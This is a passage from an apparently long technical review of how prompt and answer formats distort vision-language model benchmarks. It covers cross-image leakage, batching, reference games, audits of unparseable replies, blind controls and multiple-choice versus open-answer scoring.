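2. A detector finds the products in the new photograph and labels each one, which lets the system look up its description.
3. A language model receives the descriptions and positions of the detected products and chooses the one that fits the expression.

Lu and colleagues tried two versions of the third step. In joint matching, the model receives all the expressions for a photograph at once, about three on average. In independent matching, it receives one expression per prompt. Both versions use text-only prompts that list every detected product, so the model can compare the candidates. The table gives the share of the 855 expressions for which the system's box was correct.

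| Descriptions by | Matching by | Joint (%) | Independent (%) | Change in correct expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 78.0 | 77.8 | −2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 75.4 | 80.0 | +39 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 78.1 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.2 | 80.7 | +13 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that independent matching is better because one wrong match can't affect the others. That may explain GPT-4o's results, but then GPT-4o-mini should also have improved, and its scores hardly changed. GPT-4o's gain was two thirds smaller with the more detailed descriptions. Perhaps the joint prompt does the most harm when the descriptions leave several candidates plausible.

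The format also changed which model was the better matcher. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini matched better in joint prompts, while GPT-4o did in independent prompts. The differences would probably be larger in a test of matching alone, since Lu and colleagues attribute most of the system's failures to the detector. But these results are about text descriptions, so they don't show how a VLM handles several images.

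### Cross-image leakage

*Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how adding a second image affects a model's answer about the first. The paper uses the term cross-image leakage for cases where a model mixes details from one image into its answer about another. In one example, the target image shows yellow tulips and the other image shows red roses. The model described the tulips correctly when it saw only the target image, but chose "yellow tulips and red roses" when it saw both. When the second image showed sunflowers instead, its answer changed to tulips and sunflowers.

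They repeated this test with 500 pairs from VisMin, a set of image pairs with small differences. The models chose between a caption of the target, a caption of the other image and a caption that merged the two. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption when given only the target, but its probabilities for all three captions were near chance when it was given both images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B had the same problem to differing degrees. The models gave a single answer in both conditions, so the number of answers can't explain the drop.

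The test does not show why the answers got worse. The merged caption is a true description of the pair, so a model would also choose it if it misunderstood which image the question was about. Park and colleagues found some evidence of mixing inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The vectors it computes for different images were more alike when it processed the images together than when it processed them separately. But the vectors could also become more alike because they all reflect the same surrounding prompt.

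Their remedy, FOCUS, requires no training. For a prompt with N images, it runs the model N times, each time with one image clean and random noise over the others. Every image keeps its place in the sequence, so "the second image" still means the same thing. One more run covers all the images with noise. Each run produces logits, the raw scores from which a model picks its next token, and FOCUS combines them:

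ℓ_final = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − α ℓ_noise)

Here ℓᵢ are the logits when only image i is clean, ℓ_noise are the logits when no image is clean, and α sets how strongly to subtract ℓ_noise.

FOCUS asks for one joint answer but shows the model only one image clearly in each run, then sums the answer scores across runs. Suppose the question is which of two photographs shows a dog. If the first photograph contains a dog, the run that shows it clearly raises the score of "first". The other run does the same for "second", so the sum favours the photograph with the stronger evidence. This is close to asking about each image separately and picking the one with the highest probability of "yes". If the question is which photograph is darker, no run shows both photographs clearly for comparison.

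The results fit this reading. FOCUS helped most on tests where a model must match images to captions. On the easier part of VisMin, InternVL3-2B picked the right image for both captions in 30.0% of pairs without FOCUS and 74.3% with it. Qwen3-VL-4B, which already scored 90.7%, gained only 1.4 points there but 8.7 on the harder part. On MIRB, a broader test of reasoning over several images, six models gained an average of 0.8 points.

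One of the large gains is weak evidence of better visual grounding. On Winoground, where the two captions of a pair use the same words in a different order, FOCUS raised InternVL3-2B's image score from 6.3% to 27.3%. The usual scoring requires the right image for both captions, so random choices would score 25% and a model that always picked the first image would score 0. The model probably had a strong preference for one position, and FOCUS brought it up to about chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rise from 39.8% to 58.5% is stronger evidence that FOCUS helped the model match images to captions more accurately.

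Park and colleagues also tried having the model write a separate response about each image, then combining these responses in a final prompt that noted the image order. The table gives accuracy on MIRB.

| Model | Images together (%) | One by one (%) | FOCUS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 31.3 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.9 | 35.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.3 | 34.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5 | 38.2 | 52.3 |
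| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 22.6 | 10.5 | 22.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.0 | 32.8 | 48.9 |

All six models scored 6 to 15 points lower when they processed the images one at a time. This is the most direct comparison of joint and separate processing, but it doesn't test asking a closed question about each image. Instead, the model had to describe everything relevant in each image without seeing the others, then reason from those descriptions. It may have left out details that seemed unimportant in a single image but mattered for the comparison.

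Leakage can occur whatever the order of the images, while position bias makes an answer depend on where an image appears in the sequence. Park and colleagues tested SoFA, a method others had designed to reduce position bias, and found that it lowered accuracy on MIRB for four of the six models. They infer that leakage and position bias are distinct problems. The result is consistent with that inference, but SoFA could also have lowered accuracy for some other reason.

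### Batches, image order and the size of the set

Many evaluators combine unrelated images in one prompt only to save money. A prompt template in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) does this by giving each image its own numbered question and list of choices. Comparing the images should not help the model, so any change in accuracy must come from the extra images, the extra answers or both.

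The practice of asking several questions in one prompt came from text-only models. *Batch Prompting* (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely kept their accuracy when questions were batched this way, but that accuracy fell as the batches grew. Grouping similar questions did not help, and on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% with random batches to 70.4%.

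The effect of batching images depends on the model. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in batches of one, five and ten. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL stayed stable, but LLaVA-OneVision became less accurate in larger batches and on images that came later in a batch.

Batches of a single class instead inflated accuracy, because models repeated one label. Chen and colleagues found the same shortcut with five objects in one image. An evaluator could accidentally create such batches by reading the photographs from folders that each hold one class. Shuffling the images first prevents this.

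Evidence that batching images doesn't reduce one model's accuracy may not hold for another model, even from the same developer. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, classified images in batches because they had seen no significant loss of accuracy. They later found that o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, did much worse in larger batches, while the larger o1 and o3 improved. On ImageNet, they report 55.9% for o4-mini, 62.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 77.2% for GPT-4o. Some of o4-mini's deficit may therefore come from batching, which makes its ranking a less reliable measure of its vision.

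Large sets can also cause failures before the model gives any answer. In *AMIGO* (2026), a model must find a target image in a gallery by asking questions, but it may not ask about certain attributes. In one game, Qwen3-VL-235B received 35 images in seven batches and broke the rules by asking questions before the last batch had arrived. It then asked only one valid question and guessed wrong. In another game, with only six dresses, it spent four of its nine turns on forbidden questions about colour, sleeve length and garment length, and again chose wrongly. These games show that a wrong final choice can follow from broken rules as well as from poor perception, but *AMIGO* presents them as examples of failure, so they do not measure how often such errors occur.

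### PhotoBook and other reference games

Evaluators could replace the joint answers in reference games with one query per image. In the original PhotoBook game, each player has six similar photographs, three of them highlighted, and marks each highlighted photograph as common or different during the conversation. Imai and colleagues instead gave each model three photographs and required all three labels in a single array. A three-round game was worth 18 points, and random labels would earn 9 on average.

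| Players | Average score (of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points below the humans, but its score includes the 1.1-point advantage it had in rounds where the correct labels were the same for both players. These rounds made up 37% of the total, which implies a bonus of about 1.2 points per game. Without that bonus, the gap would be about 2.8 points.

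A revised prompt cut GPT-4.1's advantage in these rounds from 1.1 points to 0.26. It told the players not to reveal their provisional guesses, but it also made many other changes, such as forbidding them to mention file names, which could give the answer away, and warning that one player's Image 1 might be the other's Image 3. That warning addresses an error that is easy to make with a numbered array, where a player can recognise a photograph and still put its label in the wrong place.

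Imai and colleagues did not test a version with one label per query, so how much the array lowered performance is unknown. They could have measured this by letting the models finish their conversation and then asking about each photograph separately, with the conversation in the prompt.

Wu, Chou and Li (2023), in *Listener Model for the PhotoBook Referential Game*, built a specialised model that judges one highlighted photograph at a time. It reads a conversation between two humans and receives six numbers for every remark, each an estimate of how well the remark fits one of the player's six photographs. The model labelled 77.3% of the photographs correctly on sets it had not seen in training, compared with 94.5% for the human players. Without the six numbers, it scored 64.8%.

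This model picks from fixed labels, so it can't produce an unreadable reply and never has to fill in an array. Its 17-point gap to humans must therefore have other causes. It is a small model from 2023 that Wu and colleagues trained on a dataset with only 360 images, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current VLMs. But its design shows that a PhotoBook test can use one judgement per photograph while still letting the model see the rest of the set.

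#### Order and completion in the three-image game

To test whether the descriptions in their reference game distinguished the target from the other two images, Hakimov and colleagues kept the target and replaced the other two. The descriptions changed, but they also changed when the same three images appeared in a different order. Hakimov and colleagues therefore had no grounds to regard the descriptions as more than detailed captions.

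Pairs of GPT-4o players won every game on three sets of photographs and computer-drawn scenes, where a detailed caption was enough to identify the target image. If a caption fits only one image, checking it against each image separately should also find the target. With images of pentominoes (puzzle pieces made of five squares), the same model did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

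Several weaker models seem to have chosen by position. Idefics-80B scored exactly 33.3% in eight of ten types of game, each with at least 30 games. Random guessing would give exactly 33.3% in a set of 30 games only about 15% of the time, but always picking the same position would give that score every time if the target appeared equally often in each position.

Separate scores for completing and winning games can mislead in such cases. Phi-3-vision completed 18% of its reference games, or 70 of 390, but won all 70. The detailed results imply that 40 of those wins came from the pentomino games, where even GPT-4o scored at chance, so the perfect record there can't reflect good vision. Perhaps the model produced a readable answer only when the target was in one particular position, in which case its quality score of 100 would be a product of the format.

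#### Matching baskets over four rounds

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer game. A director sees 12 baskets in a fixed order and describes them one at a time. A matcher sees those 12 and four others, and must put the director's 12 in the same order. The pair plays four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and both players can ask questions. The game resembles the hybrid because the matcher sees all the candidates and places one per step, although earlier placements stay in view.

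Human pairs placed 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the last. Pairs of GPT-5.2 players, with reasoning turned off, went the other way:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 pairs, accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |

The first round shows that GPT-5.2 could describe and recognise these baskets at least as well as the human pairs. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to a failure to build common ground, since the models kept repeating long descriptions instead of settling on short names. They also found that GPT-5.2 directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, so the matcher may recognise every basket and still put it in the wrong place. The accuracy score does not distinguish these ordering errors from failures of recognition or communication.

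Follow-up games with reasoning turned on make the decline look less fundamental. In the fourth round, accuracy was 91.7% with low or medium reasoning effort and 100% with high effort. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground here either, because accuracy did not rise steadily from round to round. But accuracy started between 91.7% and 100%, so it had almost no room to rise, and they ran each condition at most twice. There are too few results to prove that reasoning solves the problem, but they suggest that some of the original decline came from losing track of the task.

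Pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 did far worse, with accuracy between 8.3% and 62.5% in individual rounds. The lowest score is close to the 6.3% expected from random placement. Since both models are capable, it more likely reflects a breakdown in coordination than an inability to tell baskets apart.

### Why evaluators query one image at a time

No evaluator appears to have moved from a joint prompt to one query per image on the stated grounds that models did not return a usable joint answer, though that would be a natural reason. Nor does any evaluator appear to have published scores from before and after such a move. When joint answers caused trouble, evaluators usually changed something else. Imai and colleagues recovered missing image references from the text of the messages and tried a new prompt. Zeng and colleagues began with GPT-4o, found that four rounds with 12 baskets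 were too complex for it, and switched to a stronger model.

The closest case concerns parts of a single image. Ramachandran and colleagues wanted models to draw boxes around objects, but in early attempts many models failed to give the right coordinates, though the researchers do not say that the replies were unreadable. They instead cut the image into a grid of nine crops, asked about each crop separately whether it contained the object, discarded the empty crops and repeated the process on what remained.

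*MC-Bench*, a test of finding objects across two images, uses different formats for different models. GPT-4o must produce one structured reply with an analysis, the chosen image or images, and boxes and confidence scores for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro first answers freely which image contains the object, then picks from four fixed options ("both pictures", the first, the second or neither), and finally gives boxes for one image at a time. The only reason *MC-Bench* gives is that its designers chose the prompts that produced the best results. This may give each model a fair chance, but any difference between their scores reflects both their abilities and the formats.

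Researchers who give reasons for separate queries cite errors that spread. Lu and colleagues want to stop one wrong match from affecting another, and Park and colleagues discuss separate processing as a way to avoid leakage. The main drawback, which Lu and colleagues also warn about, is that asking about one expression at a time uses more tokens and takes longer when a photograph contains many items.

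### Tasks that polling cannot measure

Per-image polling works only if the correct answer for each image depends on that image alone, which is not the case when the task is to find the odd one out. If four photographs show red cups and a fifth shows a blue one, an evaluator who shows the model only the blue cup can't sensibly ask whether it is the odd one out. Asking for the colour of each cup and having a program find the exception would reveal which feature matters and take the comparison away from the model, so the score would measure colour recognition.

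*MC-Bench* contains many tasks that require comparing images. Its descriptions include "the larger size knife", the animal in the more dangerous place, an object that someone has moved between two pictures, and foods made from the same ingredient. An evaluator could ask the model to rate each image separately, such as how dangerous the animal's situation is from 1 to 10, and then compare the ratings. This would work only if the model used the scale in the same way for both images, and two equal ratings would not determine the answer.

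Even a simple description can require comparison when the images are similar. "The dog" identifies one image if the others show cats, but it fits every image in a set of three dogs. Whether "the smaller dog" applies can't be judged from one photograph alone. Reference games and PhotoBook use similar images to test how well players find the features that distinguish one image from another. Querying each image separately would remove much of that difficulty or make the question unanswerable.

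Some of these tasks can be split between two models. One method in *MC-Bench* shows GPT-4o both images and has it write a phrase for each target that doesn't refer to the other image, so that "the larger knife" might become "the knife with the black handle". A separate detector then searches each image for its phrase. The method located objects about as accurately as the weakest of three human volunteers, and that volunteer outperformed every model that drew the boxes itself. The specialised detector probably accounts for part of the method's advantage over those models, since it replaces the VLM at the step where VLMs have most trouble.

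## Audits of replies that break the required format

Most of the experiments so far infer format failures from changes in scores. Researchers can also look for them directly by reading a model's replies and recording why the parser rejected them. These audits have found that some unreadable replies are not caused by the model, and that parsers accept many faulty replies without warning.

### What a parser notices and what it misses

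Suppose a model must give one verdict for each of three photographs, and the correct answer is ["yes", "no", "yes"]. Its reply can fail in several ways:

| Failure | Example | What a typical parser does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Records an invalid reply |
| Explanation without an answer | A paragraph about each dog | Records an invalid reply |
| Unfinished reply | Reasoning that hits the length limit | Records an invalid reply |
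| Wrong number of items | ["yes", "yes"] | Rejects the reply if it counts the items, otherwise may assign the second verdict to the wrong photograph |
| Null field | ["yes", null, "yes"] | Often accepts the reply and scores the second verdict as wrong |
| Copied template | ["yes", "yes", "no"], the sample answer in the prompt | Accepts the reply and scores one verdict as right |
| Valid form, wrong meaning | ["no", "yes", "no"], because the model marked the photographs that don't match | Accepts the reply and scores all three verdicts as wrong |

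A valid-reply rate of 100% does not rule out null fields, copied templates, inverted answers or coordinates in the wrong units. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of topological reasoning, also counts replies whose answer field contradicts their written reasoning, and classifies them as format failures rather than failures of vision. That classification is debatable, because the reasoning may not reflect what the model perceived any better than the answer field does.

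Some invalid replies have causes outside the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test for language models, separates wrong answers from refusals by the provider's content filter, replies cut off at the length limit, and errors in the evaluation software, such as an exhausted API quota. A parser that finds no answer may record the last three the same way.

### How often replies fail

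Zhang and colleagues sorted the 1,440 replies that ten models gave when asked to describe a game frame as JSON. Of these, 897 (62%) were valid JSON, and a program could recover another 269 (19%) with simple repairs such as correcting the syntax. Of the 274 with no usable answer, 81 were API errors, 72 had hit the length limit and 121 were unreadable for other reasons. Because API errors and length limits accounted for more than half of the unusable replies, a low rate of valid replies is weak evidence that a model ignores format instructions.

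Recent models differ widely in how often they follow the required format. *WorldPhy* collected 600 replies per model, each of which had to contain seven verdicts on a robot video. The parser could read all of Qwen3.6-27B's replies and 99.2% of Qwen3.5-27B's, but only 74.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 12.8% of those from Qwen3.8-27B, the latest of the three Qwen versions. Because unreadable verdicts count as errors, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy could not exceed 12.8%, however well it perceived the videos.

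Models can give unreadable replies even to yes/no questions. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B endlessly repeated one meaningless token on 333 of 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B failed this way on only 4, and the LLaVA models on none. Excluding these replies left at most 167 questions for measuring Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy.

Yet all eight Qwen models in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* gave readable replies every time. A failure rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, including its prompt and decoding settings. The assembly benchmark reports an overall readable-reply rate of 94.1% for its 17 open models, but this conflicts with its per-model results. Fourteen models had a rate of 100% and the other three never fell below 95%, so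 the average must be at least 99.5%. Since 94.1% equals 48 of the benchmark's 51 runs, the figure may be a share of runs instead of replies.

Requiring more fields gives a model more chances to break the format. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked ten models for an answer alone and for an answer with a self-report. With thinking off, eight of them kept at least 96.9% of their answer-only replies in every condition. When parsing failed, the fault was in the self-report, not the answer. A program that rejects the whole reply for a faulty self-report discards an answer it could have scored.

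In the same study, the closed models' unusable replies were mainly refusals, with 32 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6. All 34 occurred on inputs that contained a film poster. Refusals also depend on the prompt. In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), telling the model it could abstain raised refusals on answerable questions from 6.1% to 27.6%. It also cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 53.7% to 25.4%, so a lower refusal rate is not always better.

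### A reported "format collapse" in medical questions

*Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports very high failure rates in an audit of five models on medical image questions, but its scores do not establish the cause. Each model first gave the coordinates of a box around the relevant part of the image, then answered the question from the cropped region. If the parser could not read the box, it substituted one with all four coordinates set to zero.

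On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, the parser could not read 98.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's boxes and 70.3% of GPT-5's. On closed questions, which have a yes/no or one-word answer, Gemini's accuracy fell from 39.9% without the box step to 0.0% with it, and GPT-5's fell from 67.6% to 19.3%. For Qwen2.5-VL, only 0.2% of boxes were unreadable, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The paper called Gemini's and GPT-5's failures a "format collapse".

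The score of 0.0% was a warning sign, because a model that guesses on yes/no questions gets some of them right even without an image. Bad crops alone are therefore unlikely to explain it. More likely, the answers from the second step were missing too, perhaps because a box of zeros leaves nothing to crop. GPT-5's score also supports this explanation. If GPT-5 kept its usual accuracy on the 29.7% of questions with a readable box and got none of the others right, it would score 20.1%, close to the reported 19.3%.

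Both models could usually write a readable box when asked only for a box. On 418 such requests using images from SLAKE, another radiology question set, all of GPT-5's boxes were readable and 14.6% of Gemini's were unreadable. Chen and colleagues attribute the much higher failure rates on VQA-RAD to the more complex two-step prompt. But a failed request would also leave the parser without a box, so only the raw replies could confirm that explanation. On SLAKE's closed questions, Gemini scored 39.0% without the box step, 17.7% with its own boxes, and 44.3% with correct ones, so cropping itself did not stop it from answering.

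### How visual training weakens instruction following

Some format failures do originate in the model. In December 2025, Shiono and colleagues tested whether they come from visual instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a language model on questions and answers about images. They used two language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and connected each to the same vision encoder. They then compared the effects of different training data:

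- LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used set that contains no explicit format instructions.
- 5,000 new examples, each with an image, a question, a format instruction and an answer written to follow it.
- The same 5,000 images and questions without the format instructions, and with answers that ignore them.
- Text-only versions of both new sets, with captions in place of the images, for training the language model alone.

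GPT-4 wrote the new questions and answers using 100 format instructions from IFEval, a test of instruction following. Shiono and colleagues manually checked 100 of the examples with format instructions and found that 17 of the answers did not follow the instruction they were supposed to demonstrate.

The test had 89,160 text classification prompts without images. Each prompt specified which word to output for each class. For a positive movie review, the required word could be the natural one ("positive"), a neutral one ("foo") or the opposite one ("negative"). A model that classifies the review correctly but doesn't follow the instruction can do well only when the required words are the natural ones.

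Training lowered F1 in every case except one, in which Llama 2 received text-only examples with format instructions. Text-only examples without format instructions also lowered F1, so the decline does not require images. With or without images, models did better when their training examples included format instructions. In one sample, the version of Llama 2 trained on LLaVA-Instruct-150K wrote a full sentence where the original model gave the single word that the prompt required.

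Adding the 5,000 image examples with format instructions to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, where they made up about 3% of the total, raised F1 for both models. Recall, which here measures whether the reply contains the correct label at all, barely changed for Llama 3.1, from 66.9% to 67.4%, so most of its F1 gain must have come from removing extra words. Llama 2's recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so it also chose the right label more often.

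The extra data did not clearly harm general visual ability. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open questions about varied images, fell by 1.0 point for Llama 2 and rose by 3.6 for Llama 3.1. The test has only 60 questions, so neither change is strong evidence of a real difference.

This is good evidence that training examples can teach a model to ignore format instructions, but both language models are small and old, and the main test has no images.

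### When format compliance looks like vision

Evaluators often measure how much a model relies on an image by repeating the test without it, which is called a blind control. *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how format failures can distort that measurement. The study used 48 pairs of photographs. Each pair had one claim, such as "the cup is to the left of the bowl", that was true of one photograph and false of the other. Each photograph was tested with two wordings of the question and two ways of assigning the letters A and B to yes and no, which gave 384 items. The parser accepted only a single A or B.

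Some prompts included a hint that restated which object was which in the claim. With one such hint and no image, 380 of GPT-4o's 384 replies were invalid. With neither a hint nor an image, all 384 were invalid, so GPT-4o scored 0%. It scored 65.6% with the photographs, an apparent gain of 65.6 points from seeing the image.

When the researchers supplied a plain grey image instead of none, all of GPT-4o's replies were valid and it scored exactly 50%. The two photographs in a pair share the same question, so a model that can't see them gives the same answer for both and is right about one. The real photographs added only 15.6 points to the grey-image score. The other 50 points, about three quarters of the apparent gain, came from replacing unreadable replies with readable guesses.

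| Model | Accuracy with photographs (%) | Gain over no image (points) | Gain over grey image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 65.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 53.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 24.2 | −11.2 | −20.8 |

GPT-4o benefits from the photographs far more than any other model in the first comparison, but about half as much as three of them in the second. Its invalid replies may have been sensible, since the prompt told it to read an image that was not there. When *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from medical exam questions, GPT-5 models sometimes refused to answer, and a follow-up that forced them to guess confirmed that they were uncertain.

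Llama-3.2-11B scored lower with the photographs than with the grey image because more of its replies were invalid (55% compared with 10%). Among valid replies, 53.8% were correct with the photographs and 50% with the grey image. The photographs may have helped slightly, although the valid replies may not be typical. One of the hints raised the model's overall accuracy from 24.2% to 45.8%, mostly by increasing the share of replies that the parser could read. Accuracy among valid replies rose only from 53.8% to 55.9%.

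A grey image is not always a neutral control, since in the MapTask experiments a model answered yes far less often with blank grey images than with no image. This shift cannot affect the grey-image score here, because each claim is true of one photograph and false of the other. On a test where most correct answers are yes, it could lower the score without any change in perception. Evaluators should therefore report both the accuracy and the yes-rate for the grey image.

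### Detecting format failures in a new evaluation

An audit starts by reporting the valid-reply rate for each model and condition. An average over conditions would hide that Llama's rate varied from 45% to 82% on the same photographs, depending on the hint. Accuracy far below chance is another sign of unreadable replies, as with Llama's 24.2% on questions with two possible answers.

Comparing the valid-reply rate with accuracy can also rule out a format problem. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) added worked examples to image-classification prompts. Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy although none of its replies were malformed, so its decisions had become worse. For two smaller models, LLaVA-OV-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M, accuracy fell as malformed replies increased, and it was impossible to tell from their scores alone whether the format errors or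 worse decisions caused the drop.

Evaluators should then read some of the replies. A random sample of 30 rejected replies has a 96% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects a tenth of all rejected replies. The sample should also cover replies that the parser accepted but scored as wrong, since copied templates and inverted answers appear only there. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviewed incorrect replies by hand and found enough with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer to give them their own category.

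Checking whether the ranking changes without the invalid replies also helps. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), which tests models that answer by generating images, found that dropping invalid outputs moved SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT from seventh place to third and OmniGen-v1 from ninth to sixth. The top two stayed the same. Like any score based only on valid replies, the ranking without invalid outputs compares the models on different items.

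Comparing only items with valid replies in every condition avoids that problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) did this for three prompts that asked language models to sort documents into 16 categories. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, compared with 9 for gpt-oss-20b. Removing every document on which any of the three prompts failed raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each prompt but did not change which prompt worked best. The remaining documents may be easier than average, so this method is better for comparing conditions than for estimating absolute accuracy.

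### The case for scoring raw output

Some researchers argue that invalid replies should count as errors because users experience them as errors. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), which tests small language models as graders of text, states, "In deployment, a format failure is a failure." It adds that some invalid results reflect poor judgement. One of the grading methods it tests compares candidate texts in pairs and must produce a single winner, so contradictory preferences make the result invalid even if every reply is readable.

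This is a good argument for anyone who will use the same prompt, parser and length limit as the evaluator. It is less convincing as a guide to what a developer could achieve with the model, because some failures are easy to fix. For example, when Zhang and colleagues repaired Gemini 3 Flash's output pipeline, the share of game frames the model described almost completely rose from 9.0% to 45.1%. The 9.0% figure was fair for the broken pipeline, but it understated what the model could see.

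## The same questions as yes/no, multiple choice and open answer

Answer format can change a score even when the parser reads every reply. A model that cannot name the disease on a leaf may still pick the right name from a list, because the list shows which answers are possible. Researchers measure such effects by keeping the image and the underlying question fixed and changing only the answer format.

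### Scores with and without a list of options

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, made this comparison on the 220 datasets that test classification. Eight open-weight models answered a question about each of 9,161 photographs in three formats:

- Multiple choice, with wrong options from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop.
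- Multiple choice, with wrong options from other datasets, such as diseases of other crops.
- An open question to answer in one sentence, which a language model then graded.

Models scored 12.0 to 27.7 percentage points lower on open answers than on multiple choice with wrong options from other datasets. The highest score of any model fell from 54.9% to 35.6%. The size of the drop depends partly on where the wrong options come from. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's open-answer score was 27.7 points lower than its multiple-choice score with wrong options from other datasets, but only about 20 points lower than its score with wrong options from the same dataset.

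The drop also depends on the questions. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on A-OKVQA, which asks for general knowledge about a picture, and on V*Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution photographs. The table compares open answers with multiple choice that uses capital letters as option labels.

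| Model | A-OKVQA, choice (%) | A-OKVQA, open (%) | V*Bench, choice (%) | V*Bench, open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 78.2 | 32.0 | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.4 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 90.6 | 33.5 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.7 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 46.9 |
| Phi-4 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 73.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3 | 42.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.6 | 30.3 | 79.9 | 65.5 |

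Every model lost more than 30 points on A-OKVQA, while on V*Bench none lost more than 15 and LLaVA-1.5 gained one. A likely reason is that a question about an object's colour has few possible answers, while a general-knowledge question can have several reasonable ones. Rosenthal and colleagues made the A-OKVQA answer key by turning the correct option into a sentence, so a sensible answer that was not on the original list could count as wrong.

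The ranking also changed with the answer format. On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the seven models with multiple choice (averaged over all the option layouts tested) but the worst with open answers.

### Guessing and elimination

Listing possible answers makes lucky guesses more likely. Ranario and colleagues listed up to four classes plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", and random choices among options from other datasets scored 16.9%. If a model recognises a share k of the photographs and picks at random for the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) × 0.169.

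Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 54.7%, which gives a k of 45.5%, far above its 27.0% with open answers. MiniCPM-V-4.7 scored 37.3%, which gives a k of 24.5%, close to its 25.3% with open answers. Guessing could explain all of MiniCPM's drop with open answers but only about a third of Qwen's. The estimate is rough because models do not spread their guesses evenly.

Models can also gain from a list of options by eliminating wrong answers. A model told in the prompt that the photograph shows a tomato plant can rule out a wheat disease without examining the leaf. Seven of the eight models scored 3.2 to 7.6 points higher when the wrong options came from other datasets.

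Most of that gain came from the 30% of questions from which Ranario and colleagues had removed the correct class, making "None of the above" the right answer. Gemma-4-31B was right on 62.3% of these questions with options from other datasets, up from 45.5% with options from the same dataset. On questions that did list the correct class, its accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 51.7%. With options from other datasets, models also chose "None of the above" more often when the correct class was listed, which may hide some of the benefit of elimination.

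How many questions lack a correct class is the evaluator's choice, and it can change the ranking. If r is that share,

accuracy = r × accuracy when the class is missing + (1 − r) × accuracy when it is listed.

When the options came from other datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 66.5% if the class was missing and 29.8% if it was listed, because it readily answered "None of the above". Raising r from 30% to 50% increased its overall accuracy by 7.7 points. Muse-Glimmer-30B would rank first at r = 50% and fourth at r = 10%, although it answered in nearly the same way. Reporting accuracy separately for missing and listed classes avoids this dependence on r.

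### Option labels and positions

The labels on the options can matter more than the options themselves. Rosenthal and colleagues tested 48 layouts, combining four kinds of label (capital letters, lower-case letters, numbers and Roman numerals) with four punctuation styles and three ways of separating the options. They asked each question several times, shifting the options one place each time, so that a preference for one position could not favour a particular layout.

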